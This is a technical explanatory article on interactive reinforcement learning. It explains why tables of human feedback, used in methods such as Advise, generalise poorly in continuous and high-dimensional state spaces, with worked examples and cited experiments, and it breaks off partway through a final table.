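# Why tables of human feedback fail in continuous, high-dimensional state spaces

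## What is a feedback table, and how does an agent learn from one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also watches the agent and tells it how it is doing or what to do next. Some interactive methods store the person's judgements in a table, with a separate entry for each situation. These tables help on small, board-like tasks where the same situations recur. They help very little on tasks with continuous measurements or camera images, because each judgement is stored under one exact situation that the agent rarely meets again.

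### The reinforcement learning loop

The example throughout is a standard small task from Gymnasium, a software library of test tasks. Its documentation page, *Cart Pole*, describes a pole standing on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart.

The state is the information the agent uses to choose its next action. Here it consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, always with the same force. After each push, it receives a reward of +1 and a new state, then chooses again. An episode (one attempt) ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws all four numbers at random between −0.05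 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright, but slightly differently each time.

The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a reasonable policy for balancing a pole is to push, nine times out of ten, towards the side on which it leans. To improve its policy, the agent needs to know what an action leads to beyond the next step, and it usually measures this with the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each reward count a little less for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the rewards for a pole that never falls add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while those for a pole that will fall after ten more rewards add up to about 9.6. A push that prevents the fall is therefore much better than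 one that doesn't, even though both give the same immediate reward of +1.

The agent does not know the Q-values at first and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the best estimate from the new state) and its old one. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps exploring. This rule is called ε-greedy.

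### Why add a person, and what the person can say

Cart Pole gives the agent a reward at every step, but until the pole falls, a clumsy push earns as much as a good one. The rewards are even less informative in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used this task to test stored advice in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the top, so before its first success it can't tell from the rewards alone whether one move was better than another. Larger models and faster computers have not removed this difficulty. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) still counts sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

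Writing a more helpful reward function takes expertise. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, argue that non-experts will find it easier to give feedback than to design a reward. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that trainers don't need to be good at the task as long as they can judge the agent's behaviour accurately. They cite an experiment in which an agent outperformed the people whose judgements it had learned from.

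A trainer can give evaluative feedback or advice. Evaluative feedback judges what the agent just did, for example as "right" or "wrong". Advice recommends an action to take in the current state. For the pole, "wrong" after a push to the left is evaluative feedback, and "push right" before the next step is advice. Advice carries more information when there are many actions, since "wrong" rules out only one of them, but the trainer has to know which action to recommend before the agent acts.

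Advice was more reliable than evaluative feedback in an earlier trial with people on Mountain Car, which Bignold and colleagues used as the basis for their "realistic" simulated trainers (programs that stand in for a person). People giving advice were correct about 95% of the time and gave it on about 47% of steps. People giving evaluative feedback were correct 48% of the time and gave it on 27% of steps. A yes-or-no judgement that is correct 48% of the time is no better than chance, so we can't assume that human labels are accurate. However, this was a single task, and it is hard to judge because the car often has to drive away from its goal.

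The literature does not consistently distinguish "advice" from "feedback". In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) found papers that use "advice" to mean evaluative feedback, demonstrations or even constraints on action values. The most important algorithm for what follows is called Advise, but it takes evaluative feedback as input.

### The table and its alternative

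A feedback table is a memory with a separate entry for each state, or for each state-action pair, in which no entry affects another state. Take a robot on a grid of five columns and five rows, with the goal in the bottom right corner, at column 5, row 1. The robot can move north, south, east or west, so the table has 25 × 4 = 100 entries. Suppose that a trainer has watched for a few minutes and has labelled some of the robot's moves along the bottom row:

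| State (column, row) | Action | "Right" labels | "Wrong" labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | east | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| (1, 1) | west | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | north | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (2, 1) | east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | any of the four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trainer mistakenly labeled moving east from (1, 1) "wrong" once, but the other three labels for that move outweigh the mistake. Repeated labels on the same entry average out errors, which is a strength of tables. But the four labels for moving east from (1, 1) don't affect the entry for moving east from (2, 1), the next cell, where the same move is just as good. Of the 100 entries, 97 still hold their starting value.

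The alternative is a function with shared parameters, which computes its output from the state using a limited set of adjustable numbers. Every state uses the same numbers, so a correction in one state changes the output in others. For the pole, let f(θ) = wθ estimate the trainer's opinion of "push right", where θ is the pole's angle in degrees, positive when it leans to the right, and w is a single parameter that starts at 0. Suppose the trainer says "right", which counts as +1, after a push to the right at θ = 3. A standard correction adds the learning rate times the error times the input to w. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 3, so w becomes 0.3. The estimate at 3 degrees rises to 0.9. At 3.1 degrees, where the trainer has given no feedback, it rises to 0.93, and at −3 degrees it falls to −0.9.

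In a table, the same label would have changed only the entry for one exact combination of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. The function has used it to produce estimates for every angle, including the estimate that pushing right is a mistake when the pole leans left. That estimate happens to be correct, but the agent was never told this, and with a less suitable formula the estimate could just as easily have been wrong. A table does not have this risk.

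An agent's designer must also choose whether to store Q-values in a table or compute them with a function, and can choose differently for Q-values than for feedback. Modern agents usually compute Q-values with a neural network, a function with very many shared parameters, which makes it possible for them to learn from images. Such an agent could still keep its human feedback in a table, but it would then generalise only from its own experience and not from its trainer's labels.

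### Five ways to use a table

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise and compared it with tabular versions of three older methods. The simulated trainer used a list, written by a person, of the best action in every state. The test tasks were versions of Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger, a road-crossing game, on a 4 × 4 grid. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, all four methods collected more reward over 300 episodes in both games than the same learner without a trainer. So the tables work when states recur and the trainer can keep labelling.

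The Advise algorithm uses the labels on a state-action pair to compute the probability that the action is optimal, then multiplies the agent's own policy by that probability. Without labels, the probabilities stay at a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally likely to be optimal, so the multiplication leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

The other three methods first convert a label into a number, +r for "right" and −r for "wrong", and store it in a table H[s, a]. A second table, B[s, a], holds a weight that goes up with each label for the pair (s, a) and shrinks a little at all other steps.

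In Action Biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a]. If the entries are missing, the added term is zero and the agent chooses by its Q-values alone.

Control Sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability B, capped at 1, and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual. Where nobody has given a label, B is zero, so the agent always chooses as usual.

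Tabular reward shaping changes the reward from R(s, a) to R(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a], without directly changing the choice of action. If a state-action pair has no feedback entry, its reward stays the same. This method is a partial exception to the rule that a label affects only the pair the trainer labelled. The label still fills only one entry in the feedback table, but Q-learning carries value backwards from each state to the one before it. Najar and Chetouani note that feedback given as reward therefore has effects beyond the last action.

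Labels can also expire because of the weights in B. Griffith and colleagues added 1 to the weight for each label and subtracted 0.001 per step, so under Control Sharing the influence of a single label falls from certainty to zero in a thousand steps. If the agent returns to the state after that, the label no longer affects its choice of action.

A stored list of advised states is the simplest of the five and the only one that holds advice rather than judgements. Bignold and colleagues describe it as a lookup table. When the trainer recommends an action, the agent takes it and stores it with the current state. When the agent returns to that state, it repeats the action with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode. If the list has no entry for the current state, the agent uses its default rule, such as ε-greedy.

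A missing entry does no direct harm in any of these methods; the agent just behaves like a reinforcement learner without a trainer. But this wastes the trainer's time, which is usually the scarcest resource.

The weakness comes from the table, not from action biasing or control sharing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) define action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping with a learned function in place of H. This function predicts the trainer's feedback for any state. They used it to test all three methods on a pole-balancing task much like the one above, where action biasing and control sharing both improved on the unaided learner.

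### Discrete, continuous and high-dimensional states

Whether missing entries matter depends on how many states there are. A state space, the set of all possible states, is discrete if one can list its members separately. The 5 × 5 grid has 25 states. The number grows fast once the state includes more than the robot's position. In the Pac-Man task of Griffith and colleagues, the state also includes the ghost's position and orientation and which of two food pellets remain, which allows up to 25 × 25 × 4 × 4 = 10,000 combinations if the ghost can face four ways. Bignold and colleagues count 11,520 state-action pairs in a simulated car with on-off collision sensors and nine possible speeds. A computer can easily handle a table of that size, but a person would have difficulty filling it in.

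In a continuous state space, states vary smoothly, so there is always another state between any two. The four numbers that describe the pole and cart form such a space. A pole at 3 degrees and a pole at 3.0001 degrees are different states, and a table that matches states exactly needs an entry for each.

In a high-dimensional state space, describing a single state takes many numbers. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) uses a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 105 numbers, and mentions a household robot whose state is a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. A grey image of 160 × 160 pixels has 25,600 numbers. If each pixel can take 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 61,000 digits. That space is technically discrete, since the number is finite, and most of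 the images in it are noise that no camera would ever record, but changing one pixel's brightness by one level still makes a new state. The pole's state space, by contrast, is continuous but has only four dimensions, so the two properties are separate, and either can make a table fail on its own.

When the agent reaches a state that nobody has judged, the feedback table holds only the initial value for that entry. Nearly every state the agent meets is unjudged in continuous and high-dimensional tasks, where Wei and colleagues consider a trainer unlikely to label the same state more than once.

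## How does Advise turn labels into probabilities, and why is an unlabelled state left uniform?

Advise treats each label as a noisy observation of whether the action was optimal in that state. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer, and that errors arise between what the trainer means and what the agent receives, for example when the trainer presses the wrong button. The trainer's consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct, and the feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer labels a given action. L affects how fast labels arrive but does not appear in the formula, so a trainer's silence does not change Advise's estimate.

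### From labels to a probability

Suppose that one state-action pair has u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels. If the action is optimal, each "right" label is correct and has probability C, while each "wrong" label is a mistake and has probability 1 − C. If the action is not optimal, the two probabilities swap:

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{optimal}) = \binom{u+v}{u} C^{u}(1-C)^{v}$$

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{not optimal}) = \binom{u+v}{u} C^{v}(1-C)^{u}$$

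Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by its prior probability, then divides by the sum of the two products. With a uniform prior, "optimal" and "not optimal" both start at 0.5, so the priors cancel, and so do the binomial coefficients. Dividing what remains by C^v(1 − C)^v leaves a formula that depends on the labels only through their difference, Δ = u − v:

$$P(\text{optimal} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

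For a trainer whose labels are correct 80% of the time, it gives these values:

| Label difference Δ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is optimal | 0.059 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.996 |

Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 1, and successive "right" labels raise them to 4 to 1, 16 to 1, 64 to 1 and 256 to 1. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones therefore give the same odds as two "right" labels.

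In the grid example, the robot's move east from (1, 1) had a difference of +2, so Advise gives it a probability of 0.94 despite the one mistaken label. The same move from the next cell has no labels, so its probability is 0.5.

The formula needs a value for C before any labels arrive. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) set it to 0.7 in a test with 26 people who judged a Pac-Man agent's moves. At C = 0.5, a label multiplies the odds by 1, so it changes nothing. Below 0.5, a positive label lowers the odds and a negative one raises them. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) found in simulation that a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 helps about as much as one with 0.8, if the agent estimates the consistency correctly.

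### When only one action can be optimal

The formula above treats each action separately, which is correct if any number of actions in a state can be optimal. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state has exactly one optimal action and that the trainer has that action in mind. To ensure there was only one in their games, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for any additional optimal action.

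Under this assumption, a "right" label on one action is also evidence against the others. To find the weight of action a, suppose that a is the optimal one. The labels on a then have the likelihood for an optimal action, and the labels on every other action have the likelihood for a non-optimal one. Multiplying these together and dropping the factors that all actions share gives

$$w(a) = C^{\Delta(a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta(j)}$$

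Advise divides each action's weight by the sum of the weights to get its probability. In a state with four actions where the trainer has labelled only the third, once, as "right", C = 0.8 gives that action a weight of 0.8 and each of the others a weight of 0.2. The third action's probability is therefore 0.8/1.4, or 0.571, and each of the others has a probability of 0.143. The third action's probability is lower than the 0.8 from the general formula because assuming one optimal action out of four gives each action a prior of 0.25, while the general formula starts each at 0.5.

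### Multiplying the two policies

Advise combines these weights, the feedback policy π_F, with the agent's own policy π_R by multiplying them action by action and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

Suppose that the agent's own policy gives the four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the third has its single "right" label:

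| Action | Agent's own policy | Weight if one action is optimal | Combined policy | Weight if any number can be | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.089 |

With the single-optimum version, one label raises the third action from 20% to 50% and makes it the agent's most likely choice. With the general version, one label raises it only to 29%, and more praise would add little. Even if the agent were certain that the third action was optimal, its weight would be 1 and the others would each keep a weight of 0.5, because they might be optimal too. Its share would therefore stop at a third. "Wrong" labels, however, can push an action's share towards zero. The choice of version matters when comparing papers, because Cederborg and colleagues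 used the general version and Yamagata and colleagues used the single-optimum one.

The justification for multiplying comes from *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note on classifying stars and quasars. It shows how to merge two estimates of the same thing, such as one from an object's spectrum and one from its brightness. The rule is to multiply the two probabilities and divide by the prior, which both estimates include and which would otherwise count twice. A uniform prior is the same for every option, so dividing by it makes no difference after rescaling, and Advise can leave it out. The rule also requires conditional independence, meaning that once we know which action is optimal, the labels carry no further information about the rewards the agent has seen.

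Both factors also have to be probabilities that an action is optimal. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value. The agent draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value. They concede that this only approximates the agent's real uncertainty, because the method becomes confident too quickly. Cederborg and colleagues instead multiplied by a Boltzmann policy, an exploration rule in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value. The designer picks the policy's temperature setting, so the product is a sensible heuristic rather than an exact application of Bayes' rule.

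In a state without labels, every Δ is zero and each weight is C⁰ × (1 − C)⁰ = 1, so the agent's policy stays at (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The general version gives every action 0.5 instead, but rescaling removes this common factor.

### Why the uniform answer is correct under the model's assumptions

Choosing a prior other than 0.5 would not help with unlabelled pairs. If the prior were 0.25 or 0.9, Advise would assign an unlabelled pair 0.25 or 0.9. If the designer then divided by the prior, as Bailer-Jones and Smith's rule requires, the agent's policy would still not change.

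The cause is an assumption about how states relate to each other. Let O₁ stand for whether "push right" is optimal in state 1, and O₂ for whether it is optimal in state 2. Advise has a separate prior for each, so that P(O₁, O₂) = P(O₁) × P(O₂), and the labels in state 1, D₁, depend only on O₁. It follows that

$$P(O_2 \mid D_1) = \frac{\sum_{O_1} P(D_1 \mid O_1)\,P(O_1)\,P(O_2)}{P(D_1)} = P(O_2)$$

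The sum over O₁ is P(D₁), which cancels. Given the assumption, the estimate in state 2 therefore stays the same no matter how many labels other states receive.

Now suppose we change only the prior. States 1 and 2 are close together, and before any labels arrive we think there is a 90% chance that "push right" is optimal in both or in neither. One "right" label in state 1, with C = 0.8, makes the action 80% likely to be optimal there. In state 2, which has no labels, the probability rises from the table's 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because the prior now links the two states.

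Such links are common in physical tasks. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that the best action in a state stays the best within a certain distance of it, as long as Q-values change smoothly. Suppose that no action's Q-value changes by more than K per unit of distance, and that the best action leads the second-best by g. As the agent moves away from the state, the leader can lose at most K per unit and a rival can gain at most K per unit. The rival therefore can't catch up within a distance of

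$$\frac{g}{2K}$$

For the balanced pole, a push that prevents a fall had a Q-value of 100, and one that doesn't had a Q-value of about 9.6. If Q-values changed by at most 10 per degree of lean, the first push would be guaranteed to stay better for about 4.5 degrees in either direction. If the two Q-values differed by only 1, that range would shrink to 0.05 degrees. A feedback table applies each label only to the exact state that received it, which amounts to treating the range as zero in every case.

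Rachelson and Lagoudakis tested the idea on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, with no human trainer. The state was the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the agent could push left, push right or do nothing. Each time the algorithm found the best action in a state, it applied that action to a disc of states around it. The initial policy couldn't balance the pendulum, but the first improved policy kept it up indefinitely from random starts near the upright position. The map of best actions consisted largely of wide stripes, each with a single best action.

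The theorem guarantees smooth Q-values only if differences between nearby states don't grow too fast from one step to the next. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy that is constant in the neighbourhood, they can grow by at most about 1% per step. A pole near the upright position magnifies small differences, so it probably breaks this condition. Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that Q-values can be smooth even when the condition fails, and in their experiment they simply assumed a cautious constant. The guarantee is also weakest near the borders between stripes, where two very close states can need opposite pushes.

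So the independence assumption is wrong for most pairs of neighbouring states in a task like this, but it does keep a label from spreading to states where the label is wrong. The assumption does much less harm in a small grid game, where the agent often returns to the same states and neighbouring cells may well require different moves.

The trainer's silence can fill some of the gaps, but only for moves the trainer watched, not for states that came up later. Participants in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment stayed silent on about 30% of the moves they watched, and the agent learned faster when it counted each silence as a "right" label. This may be partly because the recorded play was better than random, and labelling every move "right" also beat labelling every move "wrong".

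### Without repeated labels, confidence stays at C

The table has no feedback for unlabelled pairs, and its feedback for labelled pairs is less reliable if the agent never returns to them, because repeated labels average out a trainer's mistakes. Without a return visit, Δ can only be −1, 0 or +1, so the general formula can only give 1 − C, 0.5 or C. With C = 0.8, a single label is wrong one time in five, while the majority of five labels on the same pair would be wrong only about 6% of the time.

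How much repetition the agent needs depends heavily on the trainer. For an optimal action, "right" labels pull ahead of "wrong" ones by 2C − 1 per label on average:

| Consistency C | Confidence after one "right" label | Lead of "right" labels needed for 95% confidence | Average number of labels to reach that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
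| 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 15 | 150 |

These labels are all on a single pair, so if the trainer labels only one action in ten, collecting five takes about fifty visits to that pair. Griffith and colleagues state that with enough time, for any L above zero and any C other than 0.5, the labels should be enough for the agent to choose the optimal action with probability 1. This holds only if the agent visits each pair repeatedly, and in a continuous space it may never visit the same pair twice, however long it trains.

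The limit of C is exact for the general formula, but the single-optimum version can exceed it because it also uses labels on the other actions in the state. If the trainer labels the third action "right" and each of the other three "wrong", the third action's probability rises to 0.842, slightly above C, even though no pair has two labels. But the agent takes one action per visit, so collecting those four labels requires four visits to the same state. After one visit and one "right" label, the probability is the 0.571 calculated earlier, well below C.

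The limit applies to what the agent learns from the trainer. Its own experience can still make it more confident.

The table also overvalues repeated labels, because it treats each mistake as independent. Cederborg and colleagues warn that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Their simulated trainer was based on a single winning strategy, so it labelled moves from other winning strategies "wrong", and would have done so every time. Agents that learned from people's labels averaged 462 points per game on one board, against 444 with the simulated trainer and 426 with no trainer. A trainer's standards can also shift. Bahrpeyma notes that people judge a move relative to how well the agent currently plays, so they may label the same move "right" when the agent is a beginner and "wrong" later. Adding up labels given by different standards can cancel out real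 information.

Several trainers can get past the limit even if the agent never returns to the state. If three people watch a recording of the same move, each with C = 0.8, and all call it "right", the odds that it is right are 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. Cederborg and colleagues' participants all judged the same videos, but each agent learned from one person's labels. Yamagata and colleagues combined trainers by multiplying their feedback policies, so a "right" label from someone with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, while one from someone with C = 0.2 divides them by 4. Filling a single entry this way takes several people's time, though, and the states around it stay at 0.5.

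If the prior linked neighbouring states, their labels could serve the same purpose, and fewer would be needed. In the earlier example, one "right" label in a nearby state was worth as much as a direct label from a trainer with C = 0.74. Three such neighbours, each with one "right" label and linked to the unlabelled state in the same way, would raise its probability to 0.958, compared with 0.8 from one direct label. Because the table treats states as independent, it leaves entries empty and loses the averaging that would have corrected the trainer's mistakes.

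Repeated labels also matter for estimating C. Yamagata and colleagues' algorithm estimates C rather than assuming a value. It uses the labels and the agent's own policy to estimate how likely the labelled action is to be optimal, then sets C to the share of labels that agree with that estimate. It repeats these two steps until the estimate of C settles. In a simulated 5 × 5 Pac-Man game, eight trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9 each labelled about 20% of the moves, and all the estimates converged to the true values. But if a pair has only one "right" label, the first round of the calculation returns the agent's own probability for that action. For an agent with no preference among four actions, this is 0.25 however good the trainer is. The algorithm gives more weight to states with more labels, which helps only if some states have several.

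### The problem as Wei and colleagues state it

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) note in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* that Advise falls back to the uniform prior when it has no feedback on the exact state-action pair, and that in continuous and high-dimensional spaces, many of the states the agent sees will probably have no feedback. In a longer version of the paper, they give the scarcity of repeated labels as the reason for Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the table with a neural network.

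Yamagata and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. They list the need for discrete states and actions as a limitation of their method, and they expect that dividing a continuous space into pieces would leave less feedback for each state-action pair. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on Advise, still accumulates labels separately for each pair.

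Wei and colleagues argue the point but do not test it. Their experiments compare Deep Policy Shaping with another method that generalises feedback and with a learner that has no trainer, but not with a table. An unlabelled pair gives 0.5 by arithmetic, so that part of the argument needs no experiment. But the claim that the agent will seldom return to a labelled state is a prediction about how agents move through their state spaces, and neither group measured it.

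## How often does an agent return to a state that a person has labelled?

In a small grid game, an agent keeps returning to the same states, so a table of labels can help even if the trainer labels only one move in ten. In a continuous task with random starting positions, exact returns are so rare that the agent hardly ever reuses a stored label. Between these extremes, how often the agent returns to a state depends most on how much randomness the task contains.

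### Small games, where tables work

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent earned 10 points per food pellet and 500 for finishing them, and lost 1 point per time step and 500 if the ghost caught it. In Frogger, the agent had to get past two cars and two water hazards on the 4 × 4 grid, and could also stay still. If each car keeps to its own lane, there are at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 states.

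The simulated trainer gave feedback under four combinations of feedback likelihood L and consistency C. Each learning curve averages 500 runs of 300 episodes. The table below shows the difference between the agent's reward and that of the same learner without a trainer, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Trainer | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
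| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Unreliable (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
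| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published version of this table seems to swap the L and C values of the two middle settings. As printed, the values would mean that Advise's gain vanished when labels were infrequent. But they contradict the column names ("reduced consistency" and "reduced frequency"), and the paper's discussion fits the names, since it cites the column with the −2.87 as the most extreme case of reduced consistency. In a separate test of Action Biasing on Pac-Man with C = 0.55, the agent also did best when it ignored the labels completely, which fits a score of −0.33 but not 0.16.

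On this reading, Advise still got about a quarter of its ideal gain in Pac-Man and a third in Frogger from a tenth of the labels. Each label was certain to be correct, so one was enough to settle the table entry for its state-action pair, and the agent returned to the state often enough to use it. Advise's gain vanished when the trainer labelled every move but was right only 55% of the time. At that consistency, a pair needs about 150 labels on average before the agent can be 95% confident whether the action is right, and few pairs can have received that many in 300 episodes.

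The comparison with the other three methods is less clear because Griffith and colleagues tuned those methods by hand for the ideal trainer and kept the same settings for the other trainers. They concede that different settings might have done better. Even with these settings, Action Biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man with the moderate trainer. When labels were infrequent or inconsistent, some agents trained with reward shaping got stuck in loops. In Pac-Man, these agents moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

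Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong estimates of C, whose true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned little faster than it did without a trainer. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are very infrequent. A mistaken label then has more influence, and the state may never get a second label to correct it.

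### A game with 33,360 states

For a harder test, Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars. To get the trainer's answers, which they had previously written by hand, they ran the unaided learner 500 times for 50,000 episodes each and took the action with the highest value in each of the 33,360 states it found. The trainer then labelled half of the agent's moves, and 80% of the labels were correct.

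Advise, whose labels never expire, still learned faster than the unaided learner, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Griffith and colleagues attribute those three methods' poor results to the weights that make old labels expire, which they had tuned for the smaller game. The larger game has about 130 times as many states, so the agent takes much longer to return to any one of them, and many labels had probably expired by then.

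A table can handle tens of thousands of states, but only if the trainer can keep giving labels without tiring. If an episode lasted ten moves on average, the simulated trainer gave about 250,000 labels over 50,000 episodes. One reviewer of the paper considered the test games too easy, and another wanted to see feedback likelihoods below 1%. Griffith and colleagues replied that they had designed the games to test robustness under different feedback conditions, and that the results justified research on more complex tasks.

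### How many labels can a person give?

In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. A 15-minute session typically produced about 1,000 feedback signals, or 4,000 an hour. The large Frogger has 33,360 × 5 = 166,800 state-action pairs, so at that rate a person would need about 42 hours to label each pair once. With C = 0.8, each needs about five labels for 95% confidence, which raises the total to 209 hours, or more than five working weeks.

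Even 42 hours is optimistic, because the trainer can't choose which pair comes up next. If every pair were equally likely at each step, many labels would go to pairs that already had one, and about 37% of the entries would still be empty after 166,800 labels.

However, an agent does not need a label for every state-action pair. Many states are irrelevant to a competent player. If each state has only one optimal action, labelling an action "right" is also evidence against the other four actions. The trainer could then give every one of the 33,360 states one "right" label in a little over eight hours. But with C = 0.8, each label would raise the probability of the labelled action only from 0.2 to 0.5.

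The share of moves that people label depends heavily on the speed of the task. The Bowling agent took about 20 steps per second, and Warnell and colleagues observed roughly one signal every 25 steps, so L was about 0.04, less than half the lowest value that Griffith and colleagues tested. At that rate, an agent has to visit a pair 25 times on average to get its first label there. In the Pac-Man experiment of Cederborg and colleagues, the character stood still after each move to allow time to judge it, and people labelled about 70% of the moves.

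### What human labels and silence added in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a table can work with labels from real people. Their volunteers judged five-minute videos on two boards. An agent then played 1,000 games using one person's labels, which stayed fixed throughout. On the harder board, agents averaged 413 points with human labels, 372 with labels from the simulated trainer and 354 with no labels. A few minutes of human work improved the average over a thousand games by about 17% compared with no labels. The labels helped this much because the agent kept returning to the situations in the video. Agents without labels also solved both boards eventually, so the labels sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

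The experiment also tested whether instructions could change what people meant by silence. After the first round, Cederborg and colleagues told half of the volunteers that the agent would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Everyone then judged mirror images of the earlier videos, so that they would not recognise the moves. On the harder board, the average score fell to 371 with labels from the first group but stayed at 410 with labels from the second. Counting silence as a "right" label helped even when the trainers had been told that silence meant criticism.

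Silence can't help in states that the trainer never saw, however the agent interprets it, because the trainer is bound to be silent there about every action, good or bad:

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{optimal}) = P(\text{silence} \mid \text{not optimal}) = 1$$

Bayes' rule then leaves the probability at its prior. Even if the agent counted this silence as approval, every action in the state would get the same weight, and the agent would choose as before.

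### Exact returns in continuous tasks

Suppose that the agent's next state comes from a smooth distribution, which has a probability density p(s). The probability that the state falls in some region is the integral of p over that region. A single point has no volume, so for any labelled states s₁, …, sₙ,

$$P(S \in \{s_1,\dots,s_n\}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(S = s_i) = 0$$

A trainer could label a million states and the sum would still be zero.

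Computers round numbers, so exact repeats are possible but very unlikely. Rounded to six decimal places, each of Cart Pole's four random starting numbers has about 100,000 possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. The chance that any two of 5,000 episodes start in the same state is about 1 in 8 trillion.

Repeats are more common if the distribution is not smooth. A simulated car that always comes to a complete stop at the same wall is in the same state each time. A task with a fixed starting state repeats at least that state in every episode, and if the simulator has no randomness, the same actions lead to the same states again. However, random exploration soon makes episodes differ. If an agent with two actions explores at random on 10% of its steps, two episodes have about a 14% chance of still being identical after 20 steps, and less than 1% after 50, even if its policy does not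 change.

The most direct measurements come from research on agents that remember their own rewards. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that stores the highest total reward it has ever obtained after taking each action in each state. They reported how often the agent's current state-action pair exactly matched a stored one:

| Task | Exact matches | Starting states |
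|---|---|---|
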